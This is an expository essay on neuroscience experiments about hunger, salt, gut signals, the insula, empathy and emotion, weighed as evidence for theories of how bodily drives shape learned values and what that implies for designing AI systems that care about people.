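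After a night without food, each mouse received a pellet of chow. The glow fell by 37% within five minutes, and about 96% of the drop came before the first bite. This happened the first time the researchers tested each mouse. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect. Peanut butter reduced the glow by 54%, and by 39% when a container let the mice see and smell it but not eat it. In mice that were already full, chow did not reduce the glow, but peanut butter still reduced it by 24%.

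Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, observed individual hunger neurons through a miniature microscope on the mouse's head. When hungry mice ate chow, activity fell in 106 of 110 neurons. A wooden block reduced activity only until the mouse touched it. If the researchers removed the chow after a few bites, activity gradually rose almost to its starting level. They also paired a brief light and sound with liquid food. After enough pairings, the light and sound alone reduced the neurons' activity.

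These results bear on the claim that the body's variables reach the learning brain as input. The activity of hunger neurons seems closer to a forecast of the body's needs than to a measurement of them, and the forecast depends partly on what the animal has learned. A cortex that learned by predicting this activity would therefore be predicting a signal already changed by the animal's own expectations. The signal is still tied to actual eating, since only real food keeps it low.

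### What hunger teaches a mouse

The same team also tested whether hunger neurons can give things value. Well-fed mice ate two flavours of a gel that contained no nutrients. While the mice ate one flavour, the researchers activated the hunger neurons with light, and the mice came to like that flavour less. In hungry mice, the researchers silenced the neurons with a drug while the mice ate one flavour, and the mice came to like it more. Hungry mice, but not well-fed ones, also spent more time in a chamber where they had experienced this silencing, even though it contained no food. In a similar test with neurons that promote thirst, mice learned to avoid the side of a box where the researchers activated those neurons.

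Betley and colleagues conclude that these neurons work as an unpleasant signal, and that animals learn to like whatever comes with relief from it. This account resembles Keramati and Gutkin's definition of reward as a reduction in need. The work is good evidence that a genetically specified circuit can attach value to an arbitrary flavour or place.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the claim that deviations from an expected bodily state drive action. If they did, a mouse should press a lever that turns the hunger signal off. The team tried to train well-fed mice to press a lever that stopped the stimulation of their hunger neurons, and hungry mice to press one that silenced those neurons. Every attempt failed. The signal may be too mild or too slow, as mice usually start eating only minutes after the stimulation begins. But an animal that acts to remove the deviation should have shown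 at least some interest in the lever.

In another experiment, mice first learned to press a lever for food while hungry. Eleven of them stayed hungry and kept pressing at a steady rate over 15 sessions. Another eleven were well fed, but the researchers activated their hunger neurons throughout each session. These mice pressed about as much as the hungry ones at first, then less and less over the following sessions, until they pressed little more than mice with no stimulation. They still ate as much as before when food was free, but they were no longer willing to work for it, apparently because eating could no longer switch off the hunger signal.

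If hunger neurons go quiet when food appears, something else has to keep the animal eating. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016) proposes that the neurons' earlier activity has a lasting effect that makes food more attractive. When researchers activated the neurons before a food became available, mice came to prefer that food, and a single such experience made them overeat it later. These results may be compatible with those of Betley's team, who activated the neurons during the meal rather than before it. Natural hunger also comes before a meal and fades once eating starts.

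The work of Bacharach and colleagues on dopamine suggests how the lasting effect could arise. Hunger neurons increased the dopamine response to food, but not to an inedible object or a drug, by inhibiting cells in another part of the hypothalamus. So hunger makes food more rewarding without making everything more rewarding, and this route doesn't require the cortex to work out what the body needs. That favours Byrnes's view, but it doesn't show what the cortex learns from the same signals.

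### Learning to prefer sugar without tasting it

An animal needs to know whether what it has swallowed is useful. In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) gave mice a choice between a glucose solution and an artificial sweetener. The mice drank both at a similar rate at first, but within 48 hours they drank almost only the sugar. Mice without the sweet-taste receptor also learned to choose the sugar.

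The researchers traced the signal from the gut, along the vagus nerve, to a group of neurons in the brainstem. When they used a toxin to stop those neurons passing on signals, mice no longer developed a preference for sugar over sweetener. The mice still chose either one over water, so their innate attraction to sweetness was intact and they had lost only the ability to learn which sweet drink contained sugar.

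The team then created a preference artificially. Mice could choose between cherry and grape drinks, one of which was much sweeter. The researchers added a drug to the less sweet drink. In specially prepared mice, the drug activated the brainstem neurons, and preference for that drink rose from 18% to 61% over two days. In ordinary mice, which the drug didn't affect, it went from 19% to 21%.

This is the best evidence that an animal can need a bodily signal to acquire a value. Signals from the gut can evidently teach an animal what to drink, at least when it has a day or two to learn, even though thirsty animals in the reward experiments failed to switch to a key that sent water straight into the stomach. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar circuit for fat.

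The circuit responds to substances that a particular glucose transporter in the gut wall picks up, rather than to energy. Mice also developed a preference for a chemical relative of glucose that the body can't burn, but not for fructose or mannose, which do supply calories. Kulveit's claim that old circuits already encoded what evolution "wanted" is therefore only loosely true here, since the gut detects substances that usually came with useful food.

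The signals' exact route to the brain is also uncertain. *Neural Circuits of Interoception* (Berntson and Khalsa, 2021) describes sensor cells in the gut that can signal to the vagus nerve in as little as 60 milliseconds. Mice can't tell table sugar from the sweetener sucralose when researchers silence these cells, and they drink sucralose as if it were sugar when researchers stimulate the cells. But the paper also cites work suggesting that some learning about food doesn't depend on the vagus nerve, so the signals may reach the brain by more than one route.

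The experiment also doesn't separate Kulveit's mechanism from Byrnes's. According to *An insula hierarchical network architecture for active interoceptive inference* (Fermin, Friston and Yamawaki, 2022), the part of the brainstem that receives the gut's signals can influence the insula through the thalamus and also connects directly to the dopamine system. So a mouse could learn to predict how the sugar will make its body feel, or the sugar could simply produce reward.

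### Salt becomes attractive at once

Sugar preference takes days to develop, but a new need can change the value of something immediately. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, put rats in a box where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall with a sound. A tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

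One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt deficiency. The rats had never been short of salt. The next day the salt lever came out without salt water, and the first time it appeared, the rats went to it and were sniffing and nibbling at it within seconds. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Just before the salt lever went back in, most of the rats even licked their paws or stuck out their tongues, as rats do when something tastes good.

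Tasting the very salty water later in the same session didn't make the lever more attractive to the rats. Five days later, after they had restored their salt levels, the lever had lost much of its attraction, although they hadn't tasted that water again.

The rats couldn't have learned that salt relieves a deficiency, because they had never had one. So the genome must specify that salt is good when certain hormones are high, which supports the claim that old circuits encode some of what an animal needs. The rats learned only that the lever signaled salt. Because this is a prediction about a taste in the mouth, the experiment doesn't support the claim that animals form useful concepts by learning to predict the state of the body. The experiment also rules out any theory in which the lever's value is simply the average of past outcomes, since those were all bad.

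Robinson and Berridge measured brain activity in other rats. The lever and the deficiency together produced far more activity in parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the striatum involved in motivation, than the deficiency alone. Activity also increased in the area that contains dopamine neurons. The reward system therefore seems to combine an innate need with a learned cue, although the orbitofrontal cortex may also have been involved.

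Dickinson and Balleine's thirsty rats didn't adjust like this, which Byrnes attributes to the longer wait before they could drink. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, he illustrates this with a story about Dickinson. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon in the afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He started to feel nauseous only when he got close enough to see the melons, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. His body had already changed the value of watermelon, but this didn't affect his plans until the fruit was in front of him.

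### A racing heart makes a mouse cautious

The James–Lange theory of fear was hard to test because drugs that speed up the heart also act on other parts of the body. Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, solved this problem with a virus that made only the heart muscle of mice sensitive to light. The mice wore a small vest with a light over the chest. The light drove the heart at 900 beats per minute for half a second out of every two seconds.

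The racing heart wasn't unpleasant in itself. When the light came on in only one half of a box, the mice spent as long there as in the other half. But in a raised maze with open and enclosed arms, they spent less time in the open ones, where mice are exposed, and they also avoided the middle of an open arena.

The clearest result came from thirsty mice that pressed a lever for water. When there was no risk of a shock, pacing their hearts to beat faster didn't change how fast they pressed. When one press in ten gave a shock, mice with an ordinary heartbeat pressed at about the same rate as before, while mice with a racing heart slowed down, and three of the eight never finished the session. When the researchers inhibited the back of the insula, the pacing had less effect on anxious behaviour.

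This is good evidence that a bodily signal reaches the cortex and acts there to influence behaviour. However, the signal seems to adjust an assessment of danger that the animal has already made from its surroundings. The simplest form of the James–Lange theory would predict fear in the plain box too. The pacing also briefly lowered blood pressure, so the brain may have been responding to more than a fast pulse.

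A slow heartbeat can have the opposite effect. When mice are afraid, they freeze and their hearts slow down. Klein, Dolensek and colleagues found in *Fear balance is maintained by bodily feedback to the insular cortex* (2021) that the insula responded more strongly to cues that predicted harm with more certainty, and that the slower heartbeat during freezing damped this response. Disturbing the signals from the body by stimulating the vagus nerve upset the balance between keeping a fear and unlearning it. Inhibiting the insula had a similar effect. Feedback from the body therefore helps determine which fears last.

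### What the insula predicts

Kulveit's hypothesis requires the cortex to predict the body's state, and recordings from the mouse insula come closest to showing this. In *Estimation of Current and Future Physiological States in Insular Cortex*, Livneh, Sugden and colleagues (2020) followed insula neurons in hungry and thirsty mice as they ate or drank their fill. The overall pattern of activity changed gradually as the animals' hunger or thirst eased. When a hungry mouse saw a cue for food, the pattern briefly shifted towards the one recorded when it was full. The cortex seemed to represent the state the body would be in after the meal.

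The researchers then activated the hunger neurons of mice that had already eaten. The mice sought food again in response to the cue, but the background activity of the insula, the best available record of the cortex's estimate of whether they needed food, still had the pattern of a full animal. This supports the claim that the cortex learns to predict bodily signals, but counts against the claim that these predictions drive action.

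The activity might still matter for deciding how to get food, or for preparing the body to receive it. Fermin and colleagues point out that the brainstem and hypothalamus can already make the adjustments that keep an animal alive, so theorists need to explain what the insula adds. They suggest that it learns which bodily responses should accompany which actions. Waking up, for example, requires higher blood pressure and a faster heartbeat than sleeping. If they are right, the insula would help regulate the body but would not have to be the source of an animal's goals.

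### Somatic markers and the gambling task

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio presented his *somatic marker hypothesis*, the best-known theory of how bodily signals guide human decisions. It holds that good and bad outcomes produce bodily reactions, and the brain learns to associate these reactions with the choices that led to them. When a person considers a similar choice later, some of the reaction returns and steers them before they have worked out their reasons. Damasio based the idea on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Some of them still did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions about money and relationships.

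Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) designed the *Iowa Gambling Task* to reproduce this problem in the laboratory. The player has 100 turns to pick cards from four decks. In two decks every card wins $100, and in the other two every card wins $50, but some cards also carry a loss. Over ten cards, the decks compare like this:

| Decks | Total wins | Total losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
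| C and D | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to C and D, while the patients kept returning to A and B. A follow-up by the same group, *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), measured tiny changes in sweating. Healthy players began to sweat more before they reached for a bad deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it. The patients never developed this reaction.

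If bodily reactions warn people off bad choices, the theory supports something close to Kulveit's view that learned concepts depend on signals from the body. But each part of the evidence has another explanation. Maia and McClelland (2004) questioned players in more detail and found that those who chose well usually knew which decks were better. Tomb, Hauser and colleagues (2002) changed the decks so that the good ones had the larger wins and losses, and players then sweated more before choosing a *good* deck. The sweating may therefore reflect how much money is at stake rather than a warning.

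The patients' choices in this task may reflect difficulty reversing a preference rather than a lack of bodily guidance. The bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players first learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that losses came early, patients with the same kind of brain damage played normally.

### People who lose signals from the body

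A more direct test is to study people whose bodies no longer react. In *pure autonomic failure*, a rare disease that usually begins in middle age or later, the nerves that control the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands degenerate. Fear no longer makes these patients' hearts race or their palms sweat. Heims, Critchley and colleagues (2004) found that they performed much like healthy people on the gambling task and on tests of emotion and social understanding. North and O'Carroll (2001) found that people with high spinal cord injuries, whose brains receive far less information from the body, also performed normally on the gambling task.

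Damasio's answer is an "as-if body loop", in which the brain imitates the signals that a bodily reaction would have produced. Someone who had felt their heart race for fifty years might no longer need it to race. This is plausible, but it makes the theory much harder to disprove, and it means accepting that adults can choose well without the actual reaction.

Patients with autonomic failure or a spinal injury still receive some bodily signals. Autonomic failure mainly affects the nerves that carry commands out to the organs, and a spinal injury leaves the vagus nerve intact. Hormones and nutrients in the blood also act directly on the brain, as Berntson and Khalsa point out. These patients therefore show that people can make sensible choices without a racing heart, but not what would happen to someone who had never been able to feel hunger.

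Damage to the insula removes much more of the cortex's information about the body. Yet *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula* (Damasio, Damasio and Tranel, 2013) reports that a man who had lost the insula on both sides to a brain infection still felt pain, pleasure, hunger, thirst, happiness and sadness. Damasio and his colleagues concluded that the brainstem can support feelings. Any version of Kulveit's hypothesis in which the body reaches the mind only through the insula is therefore wrong.

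The insula may matter more for particular learned wants. For *Damage to the Insula Disrupts Addiction to Cigarette Smoking*, Naqvi, Rudrauf and colleagues (2007) interviewed people who had smoked before suffering brain damage. Of the 13 quitters with insula damage, 12 said they had quit easily and no longer felt the urge to smoke, compared with 4 of the 19 quitters with damage elsewhere. The study relied on people's memories, and a serious brain injury gives anyone a reason to quit. Still, people acquire the urge to smoke through a drug's effects on the body, and it seems that losing the insula can remove that urge while leaving hunger in place.

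A breathing experiment gives the clearest evidence that an evolutionarily old alarm can work without the amygdala, the brain region most people associate with fear. *Fear and Panic in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Damage* (Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues, 2013) studied three people who had lost both amygdalae to a genetic disease. One of them was well known for showing no fear of snakes, spiders or a haunted house. All three panicked after taking a breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, compared with only 3 of 12 healthy volunteers.

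Blood carbon dioxide is one of the most tightly regulated variables in the body, so this result supports the claim that old circuits encode things that matter to survival. It also fits Byrnes's model well, since he places many thought assessors in the amygdala. Under his model, someone who lost them should stop fearing things in the outside world but still panic when the body signals suffocation. The result is compatible with Kulveit's account too, as long as the alarm reaches the rest of the brain by another route.

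### Why counting heartbeats is a poor test

If people's values depended on interoception, we might expect those who sense their bodies well to have different emotional lives from those who don't. Psychologists have published many studies of this. Feldman and colleagues report that performance on behavioural tests of interoception is related to several mood disorders and to the intensity of people's emotions. However, they point out that few researchers have altered people's bodily signals to see how their feelings change, and that people's descriptions of their own interoception often agree poorly with their test results.

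The most common test asks people to sit still and count their heartbeats without taking their pulse. A standard way to score it is

score = 1 − |actual beats − counted beats| / actual beats

Suppose a person's heart beats 66 times in a minute during a heartbeat-counting test. If they feel nothing but count the seconds and report 60, they score 0.91. If they clearly feel 40 beats and report 40, they score only 0.61. A good guess can therefore score higher than an honest report of the heartbeats a person felt.

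People seem to guess when asked to count their heartbeats. Windmann, Schonecke and colleagues (1999) changed the heart rates of patients with pacemakers and found that the patients' counts hardly changed. Desmedt, Luminet and Corneille (2018) told people to report only beats they actually felt, and scores fell sharply. A correlation between heartbeat counting and anxiety could therefore mean that anxious people have different beliefs about their hearts, or are more willing to guess.

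In *The Pathways of Interoceptive Awareness*, Khalsa, Rudrauf and colleagues (2009) gave people a drug that makes the heart beat faster and harder, then asked what they noticed. A man with extensive damage to the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, two brain regions that represent the body, noticed the change about as well as healthy people. After the researchers numbed the skin on his chest, he no longer noticed it. He had apparently been feeling his heart thump against his chest wall. Healthy people could still feel their hearts pounding with numb skin, so signals of a pounding heart can reach the brain by at least two routes.

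Even a perfect test of this kind would measure only what people notice. Kulveit's hypothesis doesn't require people to notice bodily signals, since the brain could learn to predict even an unfelt one such as blood acidity. Someone who can't count their heartbeats may therefore have a world model as closely tied to bodily signals as anyone else's.

### Acquiring values, keeping them and adjusting them

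Kulveit was unclear about whether adults still depend on their bodily signals or only needed them to learn sensible habits. The experiments suggest the answer differs for acquiring, keeping and adjusting a value.

Some values clearly depend on bodily signals to develop. The sugar experiment shows this in mice, and children who can't feel pain show it in humans. Cox, Reimann and colleagues (2006), in *An SCN9A Channelopathy Causes Congenital Inability to Experience Pain*, studied families in Pakistan in which some children had never felt pain and had injured their lips or tongues by biting them. One boy earned money by putting knives through his arms and walking on hot coals. He died before his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off a roof. Seeing injuries and presumably hearing plenty of warnings didn't teach these children the caution that other children learn from pain.

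Other values are partly innate. The salt-deprived rats didn't need to learn that salt was good for them, and mice without the sugar circuit still liked sweet drinks. Taste can partly indicate a food's value before the body registers its effects, so a genome doesn't have to tie every food to its eventual effect.

The evidence is less consistent on whether bodily signals are needed to keep learned values. People with autonomic failure or insula damage kept most of their values, as we would expect if bodily signals were mainly needed to bootstrap them. But these people usually lost the signals in adulthood, after decades of learning. Researchers generally tested them on familiar feelings or short tasks, and haven't shown whether their values drift over many years. The mice that gradually stopped working for food suggest that some learned values fade when bodily signals no longer confirm them,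 and Klein's frightened mice suggest the same about learned fears.

The age at which an animal loses a signal may also matter. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, a review of research on feeding, reports that destroying AgRP neurons makes adult mice starve to death but hardly affects feeding in newborns. If these neurons were needed only to learn the value of food, newborns should starve and adults should survive on what they had learned. A young brain can apparently develop another way to regulate feeding, while an adult brain depends on the circuit it grew up with. This counts somewhat against bootstrapping, at least for hunger, though destroying the neurons removes a circuit that promotes eating as well as a signal to learn from.

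The evidence is strongest for adjustment. Hunger changes how rewarding food is, salt deficiency changes the appeal of a lever paired with salt, and a racing heart makes a mouse more careful when there is something to fear. The animal doesn't have to relearn its values in any of these cases. But the adjustment often applies only to what is immediately present, as in Dickinson's anecdote about the watermelon stall.

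Most of the causal evidence comes from rodents, and the cortex may play a larger role in primates. Berntson and Khalsa describe tracing experiments in which three separate networks in the monkey's frontal cortex connected to the adrenal gland, which releases stress hormones. The rat's connections were more limited and came mainly from areas that control movement. A person's thoughts may therefore influence the body, and the signals it sends back, in ways that a rat's can't.

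## Can built-in drives reach other people and abstract values?

Hunger, pain and a racing heart give an animal information about its own body, but the body has no sensor for how a friend is doing. If Anna breaks her leg on another continent, the signals from Ben's body don't change. An AI system that served people well would have to care about their welfare, so concern for others is the hardest test of the brain as a template for alignment. Turner doubted that bodily signals could explain even love for family.

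### A need for company

An animal can detect company more easily than welfare, because other animals touch its body. *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis* uses the term *social homeostasis* for how animals regulate the amount and quality of their social contact. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has found neurons in mice that seem to regulate this contact. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), Liu, Rahman and colleagues kept adult female mice alone for up to five days and then reunited them with their siblings. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more contact it sought, and an hour together made up for five days apart.

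The team recorded from a small area of the hypothalamus and found two groups of neurons. One group was active while a mouse was alone and went quiet as soon as the mouse had company. The other group became active when the mouse was reunited with others, and has connections that can inhibit the first. When the researchers activated the isolation neurons with light, mice that already had company sought more of it, and they avoided a chamber where they received this stimulation. Going without food didn't activate either group.

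The circuit depends mainly on touch. Some mice could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider but not touch them, and after three days they wanted contact as much as mice that had been entirely alone. Isolated mice also liked running through a tunnel lined with soft cloth. After 30 trips they sought less contact with other mice, but running through a bare tunnel made no difference. The cloth inhibited more than 90% of the isolation neurons.

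So the genome can specify a need for company by using signals from the skin, whose location is genetically fixed. Social drives don't all have to develop out of hunger or cold. The circuit also fits Byrnes's account, because the reunion neurons connect to the area that contains dopamine neurons, and the mice released dopamine when they met. *Balancing acts* (Korotkova, 2026) describes another part of the hypothalamus that combines social information with signals about food and danger, so company apparently competes with other needs.

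But this circuit only makes a mouse want other mice to be there. A piece of cloth can partly satisfy this drive, and the circuit's activity doesn't depend on whether the other mouse is well. The cloth result may not hold for all mice, since one of the two strains the team studied showed no preference for the soft tunnel.

### How a reaction to tickling could spread to jokes

Laughter is a simpler case of a social reaction that reaches abstract ideas. Asterisk describes Byrnes's theory that a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are slight signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe. Tickling and peekaboo meet these conditions for a baby, and researchers have found circuits for laughter in tickled rats.

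A thought assessor then learns to predict this reaction from whatever is active in the cortex. As the child's concepts become more abstract, so do the situations that trigger the prediction. An adult can laugh at a pun or an awkward silence, although the genome doesn't encode the concept of a pun.

Simple detectors could also help a baby learn what other people are paying attention to. Asterisk describes a computer model from 2012 that starts with an innate detector for things that make other things move. These are often hands, so the model learns to recognise them. It then uses hands to learn where people are looking, on the assumption that people tend to look at what their hands are doing.

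Both examples show how a crude signal can train a more abstract concept. But people laugh because of how a situation affects them, whereas compassion needs a signal that depends on somebody else.

### Using your own feelings to read someone else's

Byrnes proposes a source for this signal in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). Suppose Ben is calm when he meets Anna, who is anxious about an exam.

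1. Innate detectors in Ben's brainstem respond to Anna's face and voice. They switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, a conspecific being a member of the same species. With experience, just thinking about Anna can switch it on too.
2. Ben's attention moves to Anna, and for a fraction of a second the flag withdraws it from his own body.
3. Ben's cortex has learned concepts of bodily feelings, which normally have to match the signals from his body. With attention elsewhere, they settle on whatever fits the thought of Anna. She looks anxious, so his concept of anxiety becomes active.
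4. One of his thought assessors has learned from his own life that this concept goes with bodily agitation, so it predicts agitation.
5. Because the flag is on, the steering subsystem treats this prediction as information about Anna.

The assessor must not learn during step 4. Suppose it did, using the same rule as the pain predictor in the wasp example, and the weight from Ben's concept of anxiety started at 1. Anna's anxiety activates the concept, but Ben's own agitation is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight would fall to 0.5. Two more anxious friends would reduce it to 0.125, and Ben would hardly react to the next one. Byrnes therefore suggests that this assessor learns only while people are attending to their own bodies.

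Ben could detect Anna's anxiety and still not care about it. Byrnes adds one signal for whether Ben's brain treats her as a friend or an enemy, and another for how much is at stake for him. In simplified form:

value of the thought = friendship × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure

If friendship is +1, importance is 2 and Anna's pleasure is −3, the value is −6, and Ben has a reason to cheer her up. If Anna is an enemy, friendship is −1, the value is +6, and Ben enjoys her misery. Anyone who copied this circuit into an AI system would copy the spite along with the compassion, unless they could keep the friendship signal positive for everyone.

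The same circuit could make people want to be liked. It responds strongly to eye contact, and someone making eye contact with Ben is probably thinking about him. So he learns to want people to feel pleased *about him*, which Byrnes considers central to seeking status and following norms. Byrnes suggests that people differ in how compassionate they are and how much they crave approval because the circuit is active at different moments in their lives. Someone who barely notices distant voices but reacts strongly to eye contact would learn mostly to want approval.

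This brings Byrnes closer to Kulveit, because Ben's steering subsystem responds to Anna through concepts his cortex formed by predicting his own body. But the sketch is largely untested. Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the assessors, but calls his account of the specific social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". *Neuroscience of human social instincts* cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped companions, but only when they felt friendly towards them. Byrnes accepts that a simpler mechanism could explain this, since rats might just find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

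### Do painkillers reduce empathy?

If people use their own feelings to respond to other people's, changing how they feel pain should change how they respond when someone else is hurt. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues tested this with fake painkillers in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation* (2015). In a brain-scanning experiment with 102 people, those who felt less pain after taking the fake painkiller also reported less empathy for another person who seemed to be getting painful electric shocks. In a second experiment, with 50 people, the drug naltrexone removed both effects. Naltrexone blocks the receptors for opioids, including those the body makes to relieve pain.

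There is another explanation for the placebo result. People who believe they have taken a strong painkiller may simply judge all shocks to be milder. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to rule this out by giving 35 people naltrexone in one session and an inactive pill in another. They told the participants that both pills would improve the brain scans. The researchers expected naltrexone to increase people's own pain and their empathy, but the ratings moved in the opposite direction:

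| Rating | Change with naltrexone (Cohen's *d*) | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Own pain | −0.43 | 0.016 |
| Unpleasantness of seeing the other person's pain | −0.36 | 0.043 |
| How much pain the other person was in | −0.21 | not significant |

Here, Cohen's *d* is the average change divided by how much the changes varied between people, so these effects are fairly small. The study could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.43 or larger. Naltrexone also had no significant effect on how long people could keep a hand in cold water.

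People's own pain and their discomfort at someone else's pain fell together, which is encouraging for Byrnes's sketch. But the prediction failed, so a partial fit found afterwards is weak support. Braunstein and colleagues acknowledge that all the placebo experiments came from their own laboratory and that other groups have yet to replicate them. A different group did find that a real painkiller, acetaminophen (paracetamol), reduces empathy for pain.

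It is also unclear whether people share the physical sensation of someone else's pain or only its unpleasantness. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* reports that a placebo reduced activity at the back of the insula, where signals from the body arrive, which would suggest that people share some of the sensation. However, *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) found no reduction specific to the part of the body that the placebo had numbed. Byrnes's sketch requires only that people share the unpleasantness, so it is compatible with either result.

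Feeling bad about someone's pain doesn't always lead to helping. Barrett and Simmons point out that a brain can reduce a prediction error just by changing what it attends to. Someone upset by a beggar can give money or cross the street. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* likewise argues that sharing someone's pain can cause distress that gets in the way of helping them. In a 2022 experiment, the Vienna group did find that people who had taken a fake painkiller put less physical effort into sparing another person pain, but the experiment didn't reproduce the difference in empathy between the groups.

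### People who understand but don't care

Psychopathy is a personality disorder in which people show little remorse or concern for others. Many people with it can tell what others want and fear well enough to manipulate them, and they can also know moral rules. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did.

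This is evidence that a good model of other people doesn't automatically produce concern for them. An AI system could likewise predict people's feelings accurately and be indifferent to them. The evidence also counts against any version of Kulveit's hypothesis in which learning to predict other people is enough to tie their welfare to one's own drives.

One experiment fits Byrnes's sketch particularly well. In *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (2013), Meffert, Gazzola and colleagues scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched videos of hands caressing, hitting or rejecting each other. The brain areas that respond when people experience such things themselves were less active in the offenders. When the researchers told everyone to try to feel what the actors felt, the difference shrank a lot. The offenders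 apparently could simulate other people's feelings but did so less often unless asked. In Byrnes's terms, the innate signals that are supposed to trigger this simulation may be weak.

People with psychopathy may not fully understand others, though. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) found that offenders with more psychopathic traits were less likely to take another person's viewpoint automatically, although they could do it deliberately. People with psychopathy also often react unusually to threats and punishment. Their lack of concern could therefore come from a missing social instinct, from a weak response to their own fear, or from years of paying little attention to other people.

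### Did people inherit their emotions or learn them?

How much a designer would have to build in depends partly on an old dispute about emotion. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp argued in *Affective Neuroscience* (1998) that mammals inherit distinct emotional circuits deep in the brain. He eventually listed seven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic/grief, and play. As evidence, he pointed out that electrically stimulating particular deep sites produces recognisable emotional behaviour, and that young rats still play after surgeons remove their cortex.

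Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that no such circuits exist for emotions like anger or sadness. In her view, the brain starts with feelings that vary in pleasantness and intensity, based on the state of the body, and turns them into particular emotions using concepts people learn from their culture. In support, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), including Barrett, pooled 202 studies of bodily changes during emotions and found no consistent pattern that identified each emotion.

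Stimulating animals' brains can't settle the dispute, because animals can't report what they feel. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands* describes early experiments in which the psychiatrist Jules Masserman stimulated the hypothalamus of cats while they drank milk. The cats mostly kept drinking while showing emotional behaviour, which stopped as soon as the current did. Masserman concluded that these were mechanical responses with no real emotion behind them.

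People can describe the effects of brain stimulation, and Chen and Macosko cite cases in which stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame and extreme generosity. The despair occurred in a woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. She began to cry within seconds and said she no longer wanted to live. She recovered less than two minutes after the doctors switched off the current. The shame occurred in a single patient, who also felt sadness and fear when current was applied near the middle of the hypothalamus.

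Chen and Macosko conclude that compassion and social bonding, like hunger and thirst, are innate drives in the steering subsystem. These cases can't establish that, because stimulating the learning subsystem can produce complex emotions too. In *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation*, all seven contacts that produced depression were in the hippocampus or insula. One of the two patients in *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* saw a green pasture when researchers stimulated his amygdala. He desperately wanted to be there, but that isn't evidence of an innate circuit for pastures.

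Barrett could say that the current near the hypothalamus caused a strong, unpleasant bodily feeling, which the patient's cortex interpreted as shame. Panksepp's supporters could reply that this wouldn't explain why the patient felt shame rather than, say, nausea. With only one patient, either explanation is possible.

If Panksepp is right, a designer who wanted an AI system to care about people would have to build in something like the care circuit, with its own triggers and effects. If Barrett is right, the designer could build in much less, perhaps only an equivalent of bodily needs and a way to register how well they are met. But then the system's concern for others would depend heavily on what it learned, and bad training could leave it with none.

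The mouse experiments support the view that built-in signals are more specific than a general sense that things are going badly, because some neurons respond to isolation but not to hunger or restraint. But the experiments don't show that loneliness in people is one inherited emotion. Byrnes takes a position between the two, in which the brainstem and hypothalamus have many specific signals, but none corresponds exactly to an emotion word.

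### What culture adds

Kulveit thinks that bodily drives and learning from experience explain a lot about animals, but that people also have culture. In the interview with Filan, Kulveit suggested that the brain's general ability to predict lets it learn language, which gives it a second, implicit model of the world. When someone is told to imagine an animal in front of them, the words don't match their spatial model of the room, and the brain has to deal with the difference. Kulveit thinks this second model makes people's wants and concepts much more complex.

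Kulveit doesn't explain how this second model is bound to the drives. The simplest possibility is that words activate concepts that are already bound. If a friend says there is a wasp on Ben's collar, this activates Ben's concept of a wasp and its prediction of pain. Language could spread this reaction to things he has never met, for example if someone tells him that hornets are like big wasps. But words may not be able to create a value from nothing. The children who couldn't feel pain kept injuring themselves despite the warnings they presumably heard.

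Another possibility is that people have a built-in drive to meet standards they learn from others. Songbirds have something similar, because their genome makes it rewarding to match a song they have to learn. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises thousands of times. According to Asterisk, its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song. When the bird sings to a mate, these error signals are suppressed and it performs what it has learned.

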